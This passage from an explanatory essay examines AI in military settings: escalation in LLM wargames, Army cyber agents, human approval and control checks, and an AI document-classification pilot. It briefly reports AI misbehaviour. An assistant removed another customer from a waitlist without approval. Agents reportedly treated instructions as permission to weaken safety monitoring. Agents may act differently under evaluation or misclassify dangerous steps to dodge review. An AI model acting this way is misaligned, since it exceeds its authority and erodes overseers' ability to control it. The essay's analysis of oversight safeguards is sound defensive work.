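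Earlier experiments had broadly similar results. Payne cites Rivera and colleagues (2024), who found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. He also cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their behaviour depended strongly on how the researchers described the scenario.

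These results do not predict what a military system would do. Twenty-one games are too few to measure rare events, and newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested. Every game had a winner, and the models' nuclear strikes caused no real deaths. Payne also cast the models as national leaders, but militaries are more likely to use them as advisers or analysts. A model that plays a reckless leader when asked might still summarise a radar report accurately.

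A better test for warning would use the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Researchers could give officers the original data, give half of them a language model's summary as well, and count how many in each group would have escalated the false alarm to the president. The test would also need simulated attacks, because otherwise a model that dismissed every alarm would get a perfect score.

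## AI agents that act on military networks

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools. On a military network, it might search a server's records, block a connection or change who can open a file. An agent can therefore do harm directly, while a language model that summarises an alarm can do harm only through a person who believes the summary. In 2026 the US Army used agents to defend its networks, and the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI for classifying documents.

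Most of an agent's actions are too minor for an officer to care about, but there are many of them. If a group of agents takes 10,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, they will do harm about once a day. A person who spent five seconds on each action would need almost 14 hours to review them all, and five seconds is too short to investigate anything.

Some of these actions also cannot be reversed. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, described an AI assistant for booking gym classes that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user a place. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. On a military network, the equivalent might be deleting a record or sending a document to an ally.

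### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build and train agents for the rest of the command. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, revealed the group in August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. By then agents were working as data engineers and analysts, and some played the attacker in tests. The command also had 17 "agentic mission elements" and was searching the Pentagon's network every day. It had avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost.

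DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that by October the task force had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made of agents. Such teams look for intruders and help remove them. It is unclear from the phrase "mapped out" how many of the roles agents already fill. New agents first work in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and later move to the Army's part of the live network.

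Eubank said in October that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). People watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. The agents also check in with a human team every day, but that is different from a person approving each action. In August, Eubank had described people as "in and on the loop" (quoted in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*). The command has not published a list of the actions that need approval or a description of what it logs.

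The public results are mostly about speed. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Another of the command's tools, then a prototype, detected 87 per cent of malicious activity, according to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*. Without the false-alarm rate, that figure does not show how often an agent relying on the tool would cut off a healthy server.

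Eubank also said that none of the agents had "strayed to this point". That is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many actions they had taken and what counts as straying. If people had checked 3,000 actions and found nothing wrong, the true rate of bad actions could still be as high as one in 1,000, or ten a day at the pace above. The record also comes from agents under close supervision, and Eubank plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", with each reduction letting agents do things that the earlier record does not cover.

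The task force trains agents to the same standard as people and gives each one a job qualification record. This is a sensible way to define a narrow role, but it can miss that copies of one agent will probably all make the same mistake, possibly within the same minute. When one soldier misunderstands a rule, the others may still apply it correctly. The task force also retrains an agent that makes a mistake, so the agent that returns to the network is no longer exactly the one the board assessed.

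Much less is publicly known about using agents for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents in which the same command seeks agents for mainly offensive missions, including disabling an enemy's systems. The senior review of autonomous weapons does not cover cyber capabilities, and it is not known which other approvals these agents would need.

### When approval becomes a formality

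Eubank claims that agents do six months' work in two days and that a human is in the loop for all of it. These claims are difficult to reconcile. Six months is about 125 working days, so if checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a reviewer needs 12.5 days to check what an agent produces in two. The command would need more than six reviewers for every agent, or would have to let reviewers check only part of the work.

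Steve Tidwell, a threat manager in the aerospace and defence industry, argues in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* that human approval of fast agents is a "rubber stamp". He thinks that, because of automation bias, these approvals slow the work down and give only a false sense of security. He wants people on the loop instead, auditing the rules that agents follow and stepping in when an agent attempts something unusual.

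Tidwell is right about routine steps, but his argument is much weaker for the few steps that nobody can reverse. If 20 of the day's 10,000 actions are irreversible, an officer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. The officer is also more likely to review them carefully, because he or she has not already approved thousands of harmless requests that morning. Errors in these actions also do the most harm, so the rule for when review is worthwhile favours reviewing them.

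An agent that decides which of its own actions need approval could avoid review by treating a dangerous step as routine. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain therefore advise leaving that decision to system designers or operators. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), gives system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of steps that need approval.

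### Advice that the Army has outrun

The guidance is more cautious than the Army, recommending agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never with broad or unrestricted access. The NSA (2026), which co-wrote it, presented it on 30 April as covering the defence sector. Searching the Pentagon's network for intruders is hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive, so one part of the Pentagon is acting against another's advice, though the guidance is not binding.

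The Army argues that attackers use AI too. In April it took technology companies through a simulated crisis in the Indo-Pacific to see how agents might help against continuous cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). If thousands of attacks arrive at once, a defence that waits for a person at every step will fail. Breaking Defense reported that Eubank told reporters his command needed to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", meaning how much risk to accept from agents in different circumstances. This is a reasonable idea, provided that commanders settle it before an attack.

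The five countries' agencies worry about agents that achieve a goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates, because updates require a restart. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. It also warns that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on a good record under supervision.

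### A request to isolate a server

The Army's Project Griffin is the best public model of how to limit an agent's individual actions. Its agents would read data from the Army's network sensors and respond to attacks with seven kinds of command, from temporary firewall blocks to repairing vulnerabilities. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reports that the Army asked companies for software that keeps a complete record of its actions. Administrators must be able to set the confidence the software needs before each level of response, reverse its commands and stop pending ones. These are requirements for a pilot, and no results are public.

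Suppose that at 2.40 am an agent detects a server sending a lot of data to an unfamiliar address. An intruder may be stealing files, or an engineer may have set up a new backup without telling anyone. The agent requests permission to isolate the server by cutting its connections to the rest of the network. Separate software, which the agent cannot change, runs six checks on the request.

| Check | Question | Answer for this request |
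|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | May this agent act on this server? | Yes, it is assigned to this base's servers |
| List of allowed actions | Is isolation on the list? | Yes, but erasing the server is not, so the software would refuse that |
| Named approver | Does a person have to agree? | Yes, the duty officer |
| Rate and scope | How many servers has the agent isolated this hour? | None, and the limit is three |
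| Undo | Can someone restore the connections? | Yes, with a command that engineers have tested |
| Stop control | Can someone halt the agent? | Yes, a supervisor can cancel anything still pending |

The software has to check permissions at every request. If it checked them only when the agent started, the agent could keep using access that an administrator had since withdrawn. A list of allowed actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can foresee everything an agent might try. However, an agent limited to allowed actions cannot use a good response that its designers did not think of.

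Isolation needs approval even though the undo command works, because the command restores the connections but cannot make up for the twenty minutes in which a hospital could not request a helicopter. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) describes a team practising the defence of systems that support airfields, troop movements and medical care. A mistaken isolation could interrupt any of these. It can cause more disruption when systems share a platform. The Air Force's Cloud One, which suffered a breach reported in December, combines applications for command, logistics and personnel, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). An agent that isolated such a platform to protect one application could take down the others.

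The rate limit protects the network from the agent. If a faulty software update made 2,000 healthy servers look suspicious, an agent without a limit might disconnect them all before anyone could intervene. With the limit, it would disconnect three and then need a person's approval to continue. The limit would also stop an enemy who learned what triggers an isolation from provoking the agent into shutting down the network. But in a real attack on 50 servers, the same limit would leave 47 connected until a person raised it.

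A stop control becomes less useful the longer it takes to stop the agent. If an agent issues 20 commands a second and a supervisor needs five seconds to react, 100 commands will go through first. The stop control cancels only pending commands, so someone then has to use the undo function on those that went through.

### If the duty officer does not answer

The five countries' guidance recommends that an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. With the suspicious server, stopping alone would let a possible intruder carry on until someone woke up. A better default is a smaller step that needs no approval. The agent blocks only the suspicious connection for 30 minutes, leaves the server running and keeps calling people.

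The table shows why, given an assumed 60 per cent chance that the alarm is false. Its units are arbitrary, as in the opening section.

| Action without approval | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a server for ordering spare parts | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | +17 |
| Block one connection on that server | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | +15.4 |
| Isolate a server for medical evacuation | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | 0.6 × 200 = 120 | −100 |
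| Block one connection on that server | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | +10 |

The block is worthwhile on both servers. Isolating the medical server without approval would be a serious mistake, even though the agent has the same evidence in both cases. For the spare parts server, a commander could authorise the agent in advance to isolate it if nobody answers within, say, five minutes. But isolation is only slightly better than the block there, so a commander who doubted these estimates could reasonably keep the block as the default for that server too.

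If the duty officer has not answered by 2.45, the request goes to a deputy, then at 2.55 to the command's watch officer. Each of them should see the raw traffic as well as the agent's account of it, because a mistaken agent would probably still write a convincing explanation. The log should record that nobody approved the block and that the agent acted on a default, because an investigator might otherwise take the officer's silence for consent.

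The block expires at 3.10. The designers could let it renew once and, when it expires again, have the system wake a more senior officer, who has to decide whether to keep it. If the block lapsed without renewal, an intruder would only have to wait, but if it renewed indefinitely, the agent would have made a permanent change that nobody approved.

### The classification pilot

The Pentagon's other deployment uses AI to classify documents. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial to begin within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The trial uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described a rollout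 in its headline on 24 November, but no results were public by early December.

Classification involves two kinds of decision. In an original decision, a specially authorised official decides whether information, such as a radar's range, needs protection and at what level. Other staff then apply that decision whenever they write a document that mentions the range, usually using a written guide. Applying a decision is easier to automate than making one, because software can compare a document with existing decisions.

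According to Feinberg's memo, if the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the Pentagon's original decisions. It could serve as a reliable record of what officials have decided, or it could in practice decide for them. Under the current executive order, only officials with delegated authority may make original decisions, so a person would at least have to sign. The public accounts do not establish whether a person must also approve each label that ACME applies, or what ACME logs. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's question about which models the trial would use.

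In 2018 the Pentagon was already looking for software to help choose a document's classification level and stop people from sharing it wrongly, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018). The case for it is strong. In an August 2026 notice to industry, the Air Force complained of outdated guidance, high error rates and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages, which would take one person reading 300 pages a day almost 1,900 working years to get through.

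Software could read the backlog much faster, but if it marked even one page in 10,000 too low, 14,000 pages would have too little protection. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that most of the information probably isn't very sensitive, but that AI might misclassify documents faster than people do. He also worried that an enemy could piece together a secret from several individually harmless facts.

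### Too low and too high

A document marked too low may reach people who should not have it, and that disclosure cannot be undone. An official can correct an overly restrictive marking at any time, but the correction may come too late to warn an allied pilot about a missile battery.

Suppose ACME must mark a report either secret or top secret, and marking it too low would cause a loss of 1,000. If marking it too high would cause a loss of 10, the lower label is better only when the chance that the report needs the higher one is below about 1 per cent. If the report contains the warning for the pilot, and marking it too high would cause a loss of 500 by withholding that warning, the lower label is better whenever that chance is below about 33 per cent. A single confidence threshold for all documents would therefore be wrong for many of them.

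The executive order, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, calls openness and the protection of secrets "equally important priorities". Under the order, officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about whether to do so, and must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which level is right.

That rule is for an official who has considered the document, and it would be a dangerous default for software still waiting for an official's decision. But the order requires employees without classification authority to protect anything they write that they believe should be classified while an official decides, normally within 30 days. When ACME is unsure, it should likewise apply the higher label provisionally, send the document to a named official and never lower a label because nobody has replied.

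Thirty days is far too long for the pilot to wait, so an urgent document needs a deadline in minutes and an escalation chain. The official could also release part of the document, because the warning needs the battery's location but not the name of the spy who supplied it.

Either kind of error can go unnoticed. An enemy who has read an under-protected report will keep quiet about it, and a pilot who never received a warning because it was marked too high may not know it existed. Officials running the trial would have to check random samples of both the documents ACME marked low and those it marked high. If they checked only for leaks, marking everything top secret would make the error rate look excellent.
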